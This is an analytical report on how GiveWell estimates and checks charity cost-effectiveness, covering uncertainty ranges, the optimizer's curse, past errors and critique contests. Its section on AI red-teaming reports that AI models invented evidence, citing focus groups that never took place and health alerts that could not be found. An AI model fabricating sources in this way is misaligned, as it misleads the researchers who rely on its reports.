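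| Reduction in malaria deaths | 51% | 45% to 58% | 14 to 17 |
| Share of benefits from higher income later | 32% | 19% to 42% | 13 to 18 |
| Deduction for displaced funding | 32% | 58% to 14% | 10 to 20 |

None of these rows spans a range as wide as 7 to 27, so a reader who looked only at single inputs would underestimate the total uncertainty. Moving all the inputs at once to the bad ends of their middle halves, or all to the good ends, would overstate it. In the illustration, the multiple would be about 2 at the bad ends and about 77 at the good ends.

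A formula gives a rough idea of how the ranges combine. If *r* is an input's 75th percentile divided by its 25th, and *R* is the same ratio for the result, then for independent inputs with proportional errors

(ln R)² = (ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + …

For the illustration, this gives an *R* of about 4.7, compared with 27 ÷ 7, or 3.9, in GiveWell's simulation. The formula is approximate, but it shows where the uncertainty comes from. The malaria death rate contributes about half of the sum and displaced funding about a fifth. The effect of nets on deaths contributes less than 3 percent, so the range for Uganda would hardly narrow even if GiveWell learned that effect exactly.

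The ranges themselves are staff judgments, since most inputs have no statistical confidence interval and the intervals that do exist reflect only chance.

### Haber's case for deciding by a low percentile

The illustration was part of GiveWell's answer to Noah Haber, whose essay *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem* shared first place in the 2022 contest. Haber argued that GiveWell was subject to the optimizer's curse: when someone picks the options with the highest estimates, those options tend to turn out worse than estimated, because overestimates are more likely to be picked. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler and points out that the curse applies even when each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

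An evaluator might assess 200 programs that are all really 8 times as good as the benchmark, against a funding bar of 10. If it estimates 100 of them with a standard error of 1 and the other 100 with a standard error of 4, about 2 of the well-measured programs and 31 of the poorly measured ones will appear to clear the bar by chance. Those 31 will have an average estimate of 12.6 but deliver 8. The funder will get less than it expected, and will have put nearly all its money into the programs it understands least.

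Haber wanted GiveWell to run simulations and base decisions on a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th. In the example, the 20th percentile is about 9.2 for a poorly measured program estimated at 12.6 and about 9.5 for a well-measured one estimated at 10.4, so the well-measured program ranks higher. Haber also suggested funding programs according to the probability that they beat cash transfers.

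The curse does more harm when the errors are large compared with the real differences between programs. If one program is truly at 50 and another at 5, errors of a factor of two in each cannot reverse their order. The danger is greater for programs close to the bar.

Choosing programs by a low percentile can also reduce the total good a funder does. Suppose one program is certain to be worth 6, and another is equally likely to be worth 2 or 16. The second is worth 9 on average, so a funder that makes many such grants will do more good by choosing it each time. But its 20th percentile is 2, so Haber's rule would choose the first.

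### Simulating the Top Charities

For another contest entry, Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao spent about 300 hours rebuilding GiveWell's models of five charities with a range for each input, to test how much difference ranges would make. The table converts their results into multiples of GiveWell's estimate at the time for cash transfers.

| Charity | GiveWell | Simulated average | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
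| Helen Keller Intl | 16.1 | 18.2 | 13.9 to 24.4 |
| New Incentives | 13.7 | 15.6 | 4.1 to 34.9 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 11.2 | 11.5 | 7.0 to 18.4 |
| Malaria Consortium | 9.3 | 9.5 | 5.9 to 13.5 |
| GiveDirectly | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 to 2.0 |

The averages rose by 2 to 14 percent and the order stayed the same. Part of the rise comes from dividing by uncertain costs. If reaching a child is equally likely to cost $18 or $30, then $1 million reaches about 44,400 children on average, whereas dividing $1 million by the average cost of $24 gives about 41,700.

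The ranges made more difference to the question of what to research. In each simulated run, Nolan and colleagues noted which charity came out best and how good it was. Then they calculated

value of perfect information = average of the best result in each run − highest average for any one charity

The first term is what a donor could achieve by learning every charity's true value before giving, and the second is what the donor achieves by funding the charity that currently looks best. The difference would justify spending at most 11.3 percent of GiveWell's money on research into these charities. New Incentives alone accounts for 10.3 percent, because it is the only other charity with a good chance of being better than Helen Keller Intl. Learning more about GiveDirectly is worth nothing by this measure, since even its best plausible result would be far below Helen Keller Intl's. Real research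 never removes all doubt, so they suggest spending about a tenth of the maximum.

These figures have known weaknesses. Nolan and colleagues simulated each charity separately, so the moral weight of a child's life could be high for one charity and much lower for another in the same run, although it should be the same for all of them. They also admit to an "aesthetic bias". When a result had very long tails or a sizable chance of being negative, they assumed they had made a mistake and changed the inputs.

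Froolow, a cost-effectiveness modeler at a pharmaceutical company, ran a similar simulation with deliberately rough ranges. Any charity in it except GiveDirectly could have been the most cost-effective. Disagreements about values, such as how to trade years of life against consumption, tended to matter more than disagreements about facts.

Rao later adjusted the five estimates for the optimizer's curse in *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*. The adjustment uses the same weighted average that SoGive used for deworming. It combines each estimate with a starting belief, here about 3 times as good as cash, and gives that belief more weight when the estimate is more uncertain. New Incentives fell from second place to fourth. Repeating the calculation from the published ranges lowers its estimate from 15.6 to about 3.4, behind Malaria Consortium at 5.4 and the Against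 Malaria Foundation at 4.8.

The result depends on including all the uncertainty. When Rao shrank every range to an eighth of its width, New Incentives stayed in second place, and at a quarter it came third. Giving ranges only to inputs with published confidence intervals can also be unfair, because a charity that relies on an imprecise trial from the right country would look riskier than one that relies on a precise trial from the wrong country. Rao has since withdrawn support for some of the post's arguments, without specifying which.

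### GiveWell's reply

When GiveWell announced the contest results, it said Haber's entry might lead to an overall shift in how it accounts for uncertainty (GiveWell). A year later it agreed to publish more ranges but declined to base decisions on them. It argued mainly that it already discounts uncertain inputs, so a penalty on the total would count the same uncertainty twice.

For deworming, GiveWell has already cut the measured gain in income from 10 percent to 1.3 percent. If it based decisions on a low percentile, it would use a figure closer to 0.5 percent, the bottom of the defensible range, even though staff's best guess is 1.3 percent.

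GiveWell is right in principle. In the example of the 200 programs, an evaluator who knew that such programs cluster around 8 would pull a noisy estimate of 12.6 most of the way back toward 8 before comparing it with the others. If every estimate has been adjusted this way, the highest one is no longer too high on average, and a further penalty would only bias the funder against uncertain programs. Rao's adjustment has this problem because it shrinks estimates that GiveWell has already discounted.

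GiveWell considered removing its discounts, running a simulation on raw data, and then adjusting each program's total toward what staff would expect. It prefers to adjust the inputs because staff have a better sense of how much deworming could plausibly affect income than of how cost-effective a whole deworming program could be. It also worries that a single correction at the end would let mistakes in individual inputs go unnoticed.

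The reply is weaker in practice, because it works only if staff have discounted each input properly. GiveWell found that it had not done this for insecticide resistance or rotavirus. The discounts are also noisy. For example, SoGive and GiveWell started from the same deworming experiment, but SoGive kept about half as much of the effect. If staff are too generous to some programs and too harsh to others, the programs they favored will be overrepresented among those that clear the bar, so part of the curse remains.

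GiveWell's safeguard against implausible totals may bias its models toward what staff already believe. If one program comes out at 20 and another at 10, and staff find the gap hard to believe, they look for the inputs that cause it and change any that seem wrong. This can catch real mistakes, but staff are unlikely to examine a total as closely when it matches their expectations.

GiveWell admits that it cannot check either its own method or Haber's against true values, but lookbacks offer a partial test. If overestimates decided which grants cleared the bar, more grants should do worse than predicted than better. New Incentives did better, while Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A campaigns in Nigeria and the chlorine dispensers did worse. Haber would expect this result, but three cases are far too few to show a pattern. The revised figures also come from GiveWell's models, so they share any errors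 that remain in those models.

Rao's adjustment would have moved New Incentives, the one success, down the ranking, but its first grant turned out about twice as good as predicted. That is some evidence against penalizing uncertainty heavily. Cohen drew a different lesson at a webinar in June 2026. He called the estimates "pretty noisy" and warned against treating a figure like 8 as precise when it has "huge error bands" (GiveWell).

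Published ranges would allow a better test. If staff recorded 25th and 75th percentile estimates for each program's cost and number of users, about half of the later measurements should fall between them. If far fewer did, staff would know they were overconfident, even if they never learned how many deaths a program averted.

### When the model itself is wrong

All these methods assume the model's structure is correct. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right parts and connects them correctly. A simulation cannot measure this doubt because it varies only the inputs that somebody chose to include.

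Cash transfers are the clearest case of a range that excluded the later estimate. In 2022 the simulated 95 percent range for GiveDirectly ran from 0.5 to 2.0, well below the three to four times that GiveWell settled on two years later. The old model counted a small loss to recipients' neighbors, and varying that loss within reasonable limits could not have produced a large gain.

Water chlorination is another example. A simulation based on the fall in diarrhea would have produced a range around 3.3 percent fewer deaths. It would not have shown that the estimate from trials that counted deaths was four times as high. An analyst can run both models and weight their results, but has to know about both and choose the weights.

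Structural uncertainty also weakens the case for Haber's rule. If analysts have put ranges on most of the doubtful parts of one program's model and few of another's, using a low percentile penalizes the program that was analyzed more thoroughly. GiveWell tries to limit this problem by counting the same kinds of benefit for every program over the same period, such as 40 years for income gains.

GiveWell's broader answer is to rely on evidence outside the model, such as expert opinion of a program and the charity's track record. It says that four organizations it consulted in finance and philanthropy would never base a decision entirely on a quantitative model either. But it admits it hasn't settled how much weight to give such evidence or how to apply it consistently. Experts who share the modelers' assumptions also would not catch a structural mistake in the model.

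### What GiveWell has published since

In December 2023 GiveWell said it would give 25th and 75th percentiles for key inputs and add simulations to its Top Charity models before publishing them. It has provided the percentiles, but in 2024 it published its updated models without ranges for the totals because it had run into problems with the full analyses. It acknowledged that it should add these ranges, but said it would still not base decisions on them.

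Some of the difficulty arises because GiveWell chooses to keep its models in spreadsheets. The *Guide to interpreting this cost-effectiveness analysis* for nets lists a sheet that recalculates the result with certain inputs at their 25th or 75th percentile, but no sheet for a full simulation. The Happier Lives Institute runs Monte Carlo simulations at several steps of its analyses, so such simulations are feasible for a charity evaluator.

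GiveWell's July 2026 page on its grant for net distribution in Ituri follows the same pattern as the older report. For each main input, GiveWell gives a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile and shows how the cost-effectiveness estimate changes across it. The range for the malaria death rate is 0.44 to 1.8 percent a year, which by itself moves the estimate from 6 to 25 times the benchmark. The range for the adjustment for factors particular to the charity moves it from 11 to 21. GiveWell gives the overall estimate as 16, with no range. A range that combined the uncertainty in all the inputs would very probably be wider than 6 to 25, so its low end would likely fall below the current funding bar of 6.

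GiveWell (2026) tells readers on its models page not to take the estimates literally because of "the significant uncertainty around them". It does not say how large that uncertainty is for any program's total, so if two programs are both estimated at 16, a donor cannot tell whether one estimate is more certain than the other.

In August 2026, GiveWell explained its $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and again gave single figures for the total effect, including 67,000 deaths averted. Much of the research behind the grant went into the malaria death rate, the input that had contributed most to the range for Uganda. GiveWell estimated that malaria plays a part in 56 percent of the deaths in question. It checked this against a study of tissue samples from Sierra Leone, which found 43 percent, and called the two figures broadly similar. If the Congolese share were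 also 43 percent and nothing else changed, the grant would avert about 51,000 deaths.

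## How the estimates have changed and how errors are found

GiveWell gives no range for most of its totals, so its past estimates are one of the few ways to judge how much the current ones might change. Since 2016, its published estimates of the cost of saving a life have varied between about $600 and $5,500, but much of that variation comes from changes in what GiveWell was counting.

### The cost of a life since 2016

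| Period | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $890 | An outcome as good as saving a life, in 2015 dollars |
| 2019 | $592 | The same |
| 2020, as quoted that October | $2,300 | A child's life |
| 2020 grants, as estimated in 2021 | $4,500 | Average for the Against Malaria Foundation's nets |
| 2021 | $3,500 to $5,500 | The Top Charities |
| 2022 grants | $2,000 | A course of medicine, evidently for malaria |
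| 2023 grant | $3,000 | Malaria medicine in Nigeria |
| 2022–2024 grants | $3,500 to $5,500 | Averages for the four Top Charities |
| 2026 grant | about $4,100 | Nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo |

The first two figures come from a forum discussion, *Is there some kind of up-to-date dashboard…*, and measure something different from the rest. They include income gains, which GiveWell converted into equivalent lives using moral weights, so a program could have a low cost per "life" while averting few deaths. The 2016 figure was also the lowest for any charity that year. Much of the jump to $2,300 therefore comes from a change of definition.

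The next jump is harder to explain, because both figures are for 2020. *On GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life* (a_mai, 2020) quotes $2,300, while GiveWell (2021) gives $4,500 as the average for that year's net grants. The lower figure may be for a cheaper program. The estimates also depend on how other funders are treated. In GiveWell's example from Guinea, $4,500 saved 1.3 lives before the deduction for displaced funding and 1.0 after it, so the deduction alone raised the cost per life saved from about $3,500 to $4,500.

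In February 2024 the cost on GiveWell's page about saving a life fell by a third because GiveWell replaced the Guinea example with the Nigerian one, which involved a different charity. For the Against Malaria Foundation alone, the average cost per life saved rose from $4,500 for the 2020 grants to $5,500 for the 2022 through 2024 grants. Some of that increase is probably general inflation.

Changes in the estimates have four main causes, and the table gives examples of each.

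| Cause | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New data | New Incentives enrolled children for about $20 each, not $40 | Multiple of the benchmark rose from 11 to 25 |
| New data | 13.5% of young Nigerian children lack vitamin A, not 21.6% | Part of the fall in Helen Keller Intl's multiple from 24 to between 2 and 11 |
| Corrected mistake | 25–30% of young children would use nets without a campaign, not 5–10% | Nets 20–25% less cost-effective |
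| Changed method | New adjustments for how common worms are | Multiple for the END Fund, a deworming charity, rose from 4.8 to 10.5 |
| Cheap opportunities used up | Funding bar fell from 10 to 6 | Highest acceptable cost of averting a young child's malaria death rose from about $3,500 to $5,800 |

Only the last cause doesn't mean the earlier estimates were wrong. If GiveWell has more money than its cheapest programs can use, the average cost of saving a life rises even when every model is right. GiveWell expects that cost to keep rising.

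The causes often overlap. For example, one version of GiveWell's 2022 models fixed a formula for malaria medicine and updated the costs of two other charities. GiveWell listed each change separately, so a reader could tell the correction from the new data. Another GiveWell log includes corrections to the cost-per-life calculations. A donor who saw only the headline cost couldn't tell whether the program or the calculation had changed.

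### A published estimate that was wrong by a factor of 100

In its early years GiveWell relied largely on estimates from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a 2006 report that the Gates Foundation helped fund. The report put the cost of treating children for intestinal worms at $3.41 per disability-adjusted life-year, which made deworming the second most cost-effective intervention in global health, after hygiene promotion.

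GiveWell found DCP2's cost estimate for deworming hard to reconcile with another study's figure of $280. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes months of correspondence with six scholars, through which GiveWell eventually obtained the spreadsheet used to calculate the estimate. The spreadsheet contained five errors, and correcting them raised the estimated cost to $326.43, 96 times the published figure.

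Nearly all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from curing one symptom, mental impairment caused by roundworm. The table shows the calculation for Latin American children aged 5 to 14.

| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Children with the impairment | 45,060 of 208,530 (22%) | 2,253 of 1,000,000 (0.23%) |
| Severity (0 to 1) | 0.463 | 0.024 |
| Healthy years lost per 1,000 children | 100 | 0.05 |

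Three mistakes produced the first column. The spreadsheet counted every child at risk as impaired, although only about 5 percent were. It applied a number meant for a million children to a group about a fifth that size. Its source had also swapped the severity figures for two symptoms. Together these mistakes overstated the benefit from this symptom by a factor of about 1,850. The total was off by less because it included other benefits with smaller errors.

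A simple check would have exposed the problem. If 22 percent of the region's 110 million children in that age group had an impairment that severe, they would lose 11.2 million healthy years annually. The official estimate for all symptoms of roundworm in the same group was 31,000 years. The chapter had 18 authors, including leading experts on worms, and GiveWell concluded that none of these experts could have independently examined the calculation.

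The corrected figure was probably wrong in the other direction, because it left out long-term effects and assumed a high cost per child. GiveWell's best estimate for deworming was then $30 to $80. GiveWell also made mistakes while checking. Its first message to the spreadsheet's creator listed only four of the five errors and handled the long-term effects badly.

GiveWell now builds its own model for every program it seriously considers, and publishes the model if it recommends a grant. Publishing models has helped others find mistakes. In January 2013 an outside reader worked through the deworming spreadsheets and reported on the GiveWell blog that they contained a couple more errors. In 2018 GiveWell counted one funding gap twice and recommended $100,000 too much for Evidence Action's deworming program. According to GiveWell, the program itself pointed out the mistake.

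### Paying for criticism

In September 2022 GiveWell invited the public to criticize its models in a contest called Change Our Mind. It received 49 entries and awarded two first prizes of $20,000, eight honorable mentions of $5,000 and 39 participation prizes of $500. It gave another $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute for an earlier critique that had helped inspire the contest, bringing the total to $119,500. In *GiveWell’s Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions*, Więcek argues that a funder of GiveWell's size should gladly pay for even a fraction of a percent of improvement.

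The first prizes went to Haber, for his argument about uncertainty, and to Romer and Romer Present, for their review of water chlorination. The honorable mentions covered subjects such as iron fortification in India, insecticide resistance and moral weights. A GiveWell researcher divided the entries into 100 suggestions and tracked what GiveWell planned to do about each.

GiveWell thought Romer and Romer Present's entry would change its estimate for chlorine dispensers by 5 to 10 percent, and that no charity would join or leave its list because of the contest. But the entry found a likely formula error in the adjustment for other funders. It also pointed out that GiveWell discounted future deaths in its vaccination model but not in its water model.

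Several entrants criticized GiveWell for omissions it hadn't made. For instance, the net model included indirect deaths from malaria, but in a confusing and badly structured calculation, and some entrants thought it left them out. GiveWell had fixed the calculation internally months earlier but hadn't published the new version.

Froolow's audit, which won an honorable mention, also listed possible errors in the spreadsheets. Andrew, replying for GiveWell, wrote that each was either not an error or GiveWell had left it alone because fixing it would not change any grant. This is a sensible use of staff time, but small errors can add up. The Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell’s numbers* estimates that making most of its proposed changes together would cut the effect of the Against Malaria Foundation's nets by 29 percent.

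The contest also missed the largest known problem with the dispensers. Romer and Romer Present proposed changes to the trial evidence, the ages of the children saved, medical costs, discounting, the cost of in-line devices and the adjustment for other funders. None of these concerned the number of people using the dispensers, and they could not have learned the true number from a spreadsheet. In Malawi and Uganda, it later proved to be less than half of what GiveWell had believed.

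### Whether the gains from deworming fade

McGuire, Dupret and Plant of the Happier Lives Institute wrote the critique that helped inspire the contest while rebuilding GiveWell's deworming model in 2022. The model assumed that dewormed children would start earning more eight years after treatment and keep the same percentage gain for 40 years. But in the Kenyan experiment behind the estimate, the gain seemed to shrink by about 12 percent a year between surveys.

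They calculated that if it kept shrinking at that rate, the total benefit would be 60 percent lower. The reduction is about 70 percent if both versions include GiveWell's usual discount for benefits that arrive later. Most of the deworming charities would then fall below the funding bar, which was 10 times the value of cash. GiveWell knew about the pattern in the data but had not publicly explained its decision to ignore it.

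Cohen, replying for GiveWell, agreed that GiveWell had given fading too little weight but objected to the size of the cut. McGuire and colleagues had started from the average gain across the three surveys and reduced it over time. If gains fade, the early ones must have been larger than that average. Starting from the first survey's result would roughly double the initial gain and leave about 80 percent of the original benefit instead of 40 percent. Cohen also thought the apparent decline might be due to chance, since each survey's estimate was imprecise. He expected a final reduction of 10 to 30 percent. If GiveWell had made that change in 2019, it would have recommended $2 million to $8 million less for deworming, out of $55 million. McGuire later accepted that the higher starting point was reasonable.

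Cohen's remaining reason was that GiveWell's discount for deworming should shrink when the measured effect does. In his example, which uses invented numbers, staff expect an effect of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a study finds 10, with a standard deviation of 1. The weighted average is about 1.1. If the study had found 5, the average would be about 0.8, so halving the measured effect lowers the estimate by only a little over a quarter.

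McGuire and colleagues thought it was wrong to soften one adjustment because another had become stricter. Cohen's mathematics is right, because a fixed discount would be inconsistent with how GiveWell derived it. But the same mathematics makes it very hard for evidence to change the estimate, as GiveWell's later revision shows.

| Years after treatment | Measured gain in income | GiveWell's estimate |
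|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1.6% |
| 15 | 20% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 7% | 1.3% |

The measured gain fell by almost three-quarters, and GiveWell's estimate fell by about a fifth. GiveWell then gave equal weight to a fading effect and a constant one, and reduced the total by 10 percent. The size of that reduction depends mainly on GiveWell's starting belief that gains from childhood programs last, and it would have been larger if GiveWell had started from a belief that they fade. To test its belief, staff looked briefly at ten other long-term studies. Income gains shrank in three, grew in two and followed no clear pattern in five.

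### Two weeks on each Top Charity

In 2023 GiveWell looked for weaknesses in its own recommendations, a practice known as red teaming. According to GiveWell's *November 2024 Updates* (2024), staff and outside experts spent two weeks on each of the four Top Charities. They found nothing that seriously undermined the case for any charity, but identified four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. GiveWell guessed that addressing these would lead it to make between $5 million and $40 million in grants it would otherwise have passed over, and to drop a similar amount, out of about $325 million.

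In December 2025 GiveWell reported that the review had led to about $37 million in new grants and stopped about $20 million, out of roughly $340 million. Both figures are within the forecast, but the forecast range was easy to land in because its top was eight times its bottom. The figures also depend on how much credit GiveWell gives the review. If it dropped a $10 million grant and thought the review was 70 percent responsible, it counted $7 million.

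Nearly all of the shift came from correcting one mistake, GiveWell's reliance on a single source for disease figures. Comparing several sources accounted for $34 million of the new grants and $14 million of the stopped ones. GiveWell found that its usual source had greatly understated malaria in Chad, so it directed more than $29 million to nets and medicine there. It also decided not to renew a $20 million net campaign in the Nigerian state of Anambra, where it had overestimated the malaria burden.

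The other mistakes affected GiveWell's estimates more than its grants. GiveWell had underestimated how many families would get nets without a campaign, but correcting this changed no grant decisions. It had also ignored overlaps between programs. In Burkina Faso, for example, children eligible for malaria vaccines account for 60 percent of deaths under five. About 60 percent of eligible children will probably get the vaccine, and GiveWell expects it to cut their mortality by 40 percent. Multiplying these figures shows that the vaccine would prevent about 14 percent of deaths under five, so nets could no longer prevent those deaths. GiveWell also lowered its estimate for vitamin A where children receive the antibiotic azithromycin. Its report gives the reduction as 15 percent in one place and 20 percent in another.

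The fourth mistake was talking too little to outside experts. Staff spent about 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from about 60 the year before. At one conference, another funder's remarks led GiveWell to drop a possible $10 million grant for vaccines against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer.

The review also prompted checks for consistency between models. One showed that GiveWell's allowance for indirect deaths implied that malaria was responsible for close to 100 percent of all deaths in some Nigerian states. GiveWell reduced the allowance for Lagos from 75 percent to about 40 percent, which still implies that malaria is involved in roughly three-quarters of deaths there. The reviewers blamed at least two errors on the complexity of the models. The main model for nets had 225 lines. GiveWell has added summaries of 15 to 25 lines but has done little to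 simplify the models themselves.

### AI models as critics

Red teams of people are expensive, so between May and September 2025 GiveWell tested whether AI models could do some of the work. It chose six areas. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes the method:

1. ChatGPT 5 Pro searched the academic literature and wrote a summary of 15 to 20 pages.
2. Staff gave a model this summary together with GiveWell's published report and internal documents.
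3. The model listed 20 to 30 possible criticisms, checked whether the report already covered them, and selected about 15 that seemed new and important.
4. GiveWell's researchers decided which were worth pursuing.

According to GiveWell's forum post, the prompt also asked what someone from the community a program serves would say about why it won't work. The whole process took about 75 minutes of staff time per area. GiveWell tried Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro too, but found ChatGPT 5 Pro the most consistently useful.

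| Area | Criticisms | Worth pursuing | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Malnutrition treatment | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Malaria medicine | three separate runs | 3 | 0 |
| Bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

GiveWell estimated that about 15 percent of the criticisms were useful. Excluding malaria medicine, only about 7 percent were both useful and new, but that still produced six new leads from less than eight hours of staff time.

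The best of these criticisms concerned malnutrition. Programs weigh children at admission, usually when they are at their thinnest, and again when they leave. Some would have gained weight anyway, so the comparison overstates the effect of treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate. Another criticism, about chlorination, was that floods make water cloudy, which weakens chlorine. GiveWell already knew about some of the model's other criticisms, but Brendan Phillips, a GiveWell researcher, says they appeared neither in the documents the model received nor in GiveWell's public writing, so the model had not simply repeated them.

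The models also invented evidence. One criticism raised a reasonable worry that free chlorine might discourage officials from building piped water systems, but supported it by citing focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place. Another cited World Health Organization alerts about a syphilis drug that GiveWell could not find. Claims that a problem "could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15-25%" had no solid basis, partly because the models could not work through GiveWell's spreadsheets.

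By December 2025, GiveWell had the informal impression that newer models had raised the useful share to about 30 percent. In 2026 an outside developer tried to do better by dividing the work among several AI agents. According to *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, some agents investigated narrow questions, one checked every citation, one ran calculations on GiveWell's spreadsheet, and others argued over the results. For about $30, the system produced 31 criticisms of the chlorination research, 28 of which passed its own checks. The developer found no invented citations.

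That 90 percent isn't comparable with GiveWell's 15 percent, because AI agents judged the findings behind the first figure and GiveWell's researchers judged those behind the second. The developer acknowledges that the checks may have been too lenient. One of the four findings rated critical, that chlorine does little against *Cryptosporidium*, had already come up in GiveWell's AI trial. The chlorination trials presumably took place where the parasite was present, so their results should already reflect at least some of this weakness.

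GiveWell has since built its own system of agents, most of which act as different kinds of critic, and Phillips says it performs better than the original prompts. He finds AI most useful where there is a large literature that GiveWell hasn't fully read, as with syphilis. It adds little for nets, which GiveWell has studied for years, or for malaria vaccines, which have a small literature. The tools he had tried still couldn't handle GiveWell's most complex models, which have more than 1,500 lines on ten or more sheets.

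In August 2026 GiveWell reported that it had trained a model to catch errors in its cost-effectiveness spreadsheets under human oversight, which spares staff some tedious checking. It had been less successful at using AI to criticize the research itself.

### Errors that a reader of the model cannot see

The way GiveWell discovered its larger errors helps explain why checking a spreadsheet is easier than criticizing the research behind it.

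| Error | Size | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Units and severity in the 2006 deworming estimate | 96 times too favorable | GiveWell doubted the result and obtained the spreadsheet |
| No fading of deworming's benefits | 10% too favorable, by GiveWell's estimate | Outsiders rebuilt the model |
| Malaria in Chad | Enough to redirect $29 million | GiveWell compared several data sources |
| Deaths that chlorination prevents | Initially about a quarter of the later estimate | Researchers collected unpublished death counts |
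| Users of chlorine dispensers | More than twice the real number | A study in Kenya, then independent surveys |
| Cash recipients' neighbors | Roughly half the program's value missing | A large new trial |

A patient reader of the spreadsheet could have found the first two errors. Finding the third required a second source of data, and finding the last three required new measurements.

Reviewers also tend to accept the structure of the model they examine. Contest entrants had to address GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, and the AI models started from GiveWell's reports. If GiveWell shares an assumption with most of the field, such as how childhood disease affects adult earnings, both may treat it as background knowledge. The researchers who sort the AI models' criticisms share such assumptions too, so they might reasonably put a criticism of one among the 85 percent that seemed unimportant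 or mistaken.

In its December 2025 report, GiveWell scored its progress on each of the 14 issues out of 10. It gave itself 8 for comparing disease data and for consistency between models. Its lowest score was 4, for factors its models may leave out. It had made some progress on one such factor, the protection that vaccinated children give to others. Staff had feared that ignoring this protection understated the benefits of vaccination by 40 to 100 percent, but after talking to disease modelers, they now think the figure is about 10 to 25 percent.

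GiveWell scored itself 5 on how its grants affect other funders, a question it can't answer by rereading its models. It paid the Center for Global Development, a research institute, $197,000 to ask governments and other donors how they choose programs and whether GiveWell's money changes what they do. It postponed most of its other work on the question after the US aid cuts, when those donors' plans were changing quickly.

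## Grants for new programs, policy and research

GiveWell can check its model of a Top Charity against trials, surveys and past spending. It has far less evidence for a program that nobody runs yet or a law that no government has passed. It still estimates how cost-effective these grants are, but the estimates depend mainly on how likely staff think a grant is to succeed and what they expect to happen if it does.

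### The money outside the Top Charities

In its 2025 metrics year, GiveWell directed $303 million, or 71 percent of its money, outside its Top Charities. The share had been 24 percent the year before and had never been a majority. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) attributes the change to how much money the Top Charities needed that year, not to a lower opinion of them.

The 71 percent overstates how much went to unproven work. The largest item was $63 million for ordinary bed nets, which GiveWell funded through Malaria Consortium instead of the Against Malaria Foundation. Without those nets, the other programs would account for 56 percent of the total, and that share still includes a lot of malnutrition treatment and vaccination. In 2025, GiveWell made only 18 grants, worth about $39 million, specifically to inform later decisions.

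Much larger sums are coming from Coefficient Giving, which has committed $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. Of this, $1 billion is for 2026, $1.5 billion is for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027, and $2 billion is for malaria programs in 2027 and 2028. Reid expects the extra money to lower the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's marginal grants. Finding new programs is one way to slow that decline.

### Starting a program that nobody runs

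GiveWell sometimes finds a promising program but no organization ready to run it on a large scale. GiveWell's *Clinton Health Access Initiative* (2022) describes one response, a grant of about $10 million to the global health nonprofit of that name (CHAI) for an incubator that looks for and assesses such programs. GiveWell renewed the grant in 2025 with another $11.3 million. GiveWell's *Evidence Action Accelerator* (2022) explains a four-year, $14 million renewal for a similar unit at Evidence Action.

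An incubator helps few people directly. It is worth funding if it creates a better use for money that GiveWell will spend later, so the basic formula is

value per dollar = p × F × (V − W) ÷ C

p is the chance that a program succeeds and grows, F is the later funding it receives, V is the program's cost-effectiveness as a multiple of the benchmark, W is the multiple that funding would have achieved elsewhere, and C is the cost of the incubation grant.

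For CHAI, C is about $10 million. Suppose that a successful program would be 15 times as cost-effective as the benchmark (an invented figure), and that GiveWell's money would otherwise achieve 10 times the benchmark, roughly the funding bar at the time. Each dollar later spent on the program then adds 5 times the benchmark's value. For the incubator to be worth 10 times the benchmark, p × F has to be $20 million. If the chance of success is one in five, the successful program must eventually absorb $100 million in funding.

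That is a lot, but GiveWell has directed more than $140 million to New Incentives, a vaccination program in Nigeria, since making it a Top Charity in 2020.

### Bringing a policy change forward

In 2018 GiveWell rated its best charities at about 4 to 10 times the value of cash transfers and wondered whether influencing governments could do much better. GiveWell's *Considering policy advocacy organizations* (2018) gives three reasons why it could. A little advocacy can redirect a lot of public money, a law may stay in force for years, and only governments can take some measures, such as taxing tobacco. GiveWell looked for problems that cause great harm and attract few donors. For example, it estimated that lead exposure does about a third as much harm as tobacco but receives a tenth of the philanthropic funding.

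In 2017, GiveWell made one of its first policy grants, $1.3 million to the Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention (CPSP). CPSP identifies the pesticides that account for most suicides in a country and helps the government ban them. Many attempts are impulsive, and people tend to use whatever is at hand, so more of them survive if the products on farms are less toxic. Most survivors do not later die by suicide. In a meta-analysis of 177 studies, 3.9 percent had died by suicide within five years.

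A policy grant needs three inputs that a net campaign does not:

value per dollar = p × k × T × (B × E × W ÷ C)

The part in brackets is the familiar calculation, where B is yearly deaths, E is the share prevented, W is a moral weight (no longer the alternative use of money) and C is the cost. The new inputs are p, the chance that the policy changes; k, the credit due to the grantee; and T, how many years sooner the change comes.

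In 2019 Nepal banned the two pesticides most often used in suicides there. GiveWell's *Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention* gives the figures for working out what the 2017 grant achieved.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of change (p) | 1 | The ban had already passed |
| Credit due to CPSP (k) | 0.95 | GiveWell's confidence that the ban would not have happened otherwise |
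| Years sooner (T) | 9 | A default of ten, less one |
| Deaths prevented a year (B × E) | 380 of about 700 | CPSP's data and hospital death rates |
| Moral weight (W) | 58 | 80 percent of the weight for an older person's malaria death |
| Cost (C) | $1.3 million | The grant |

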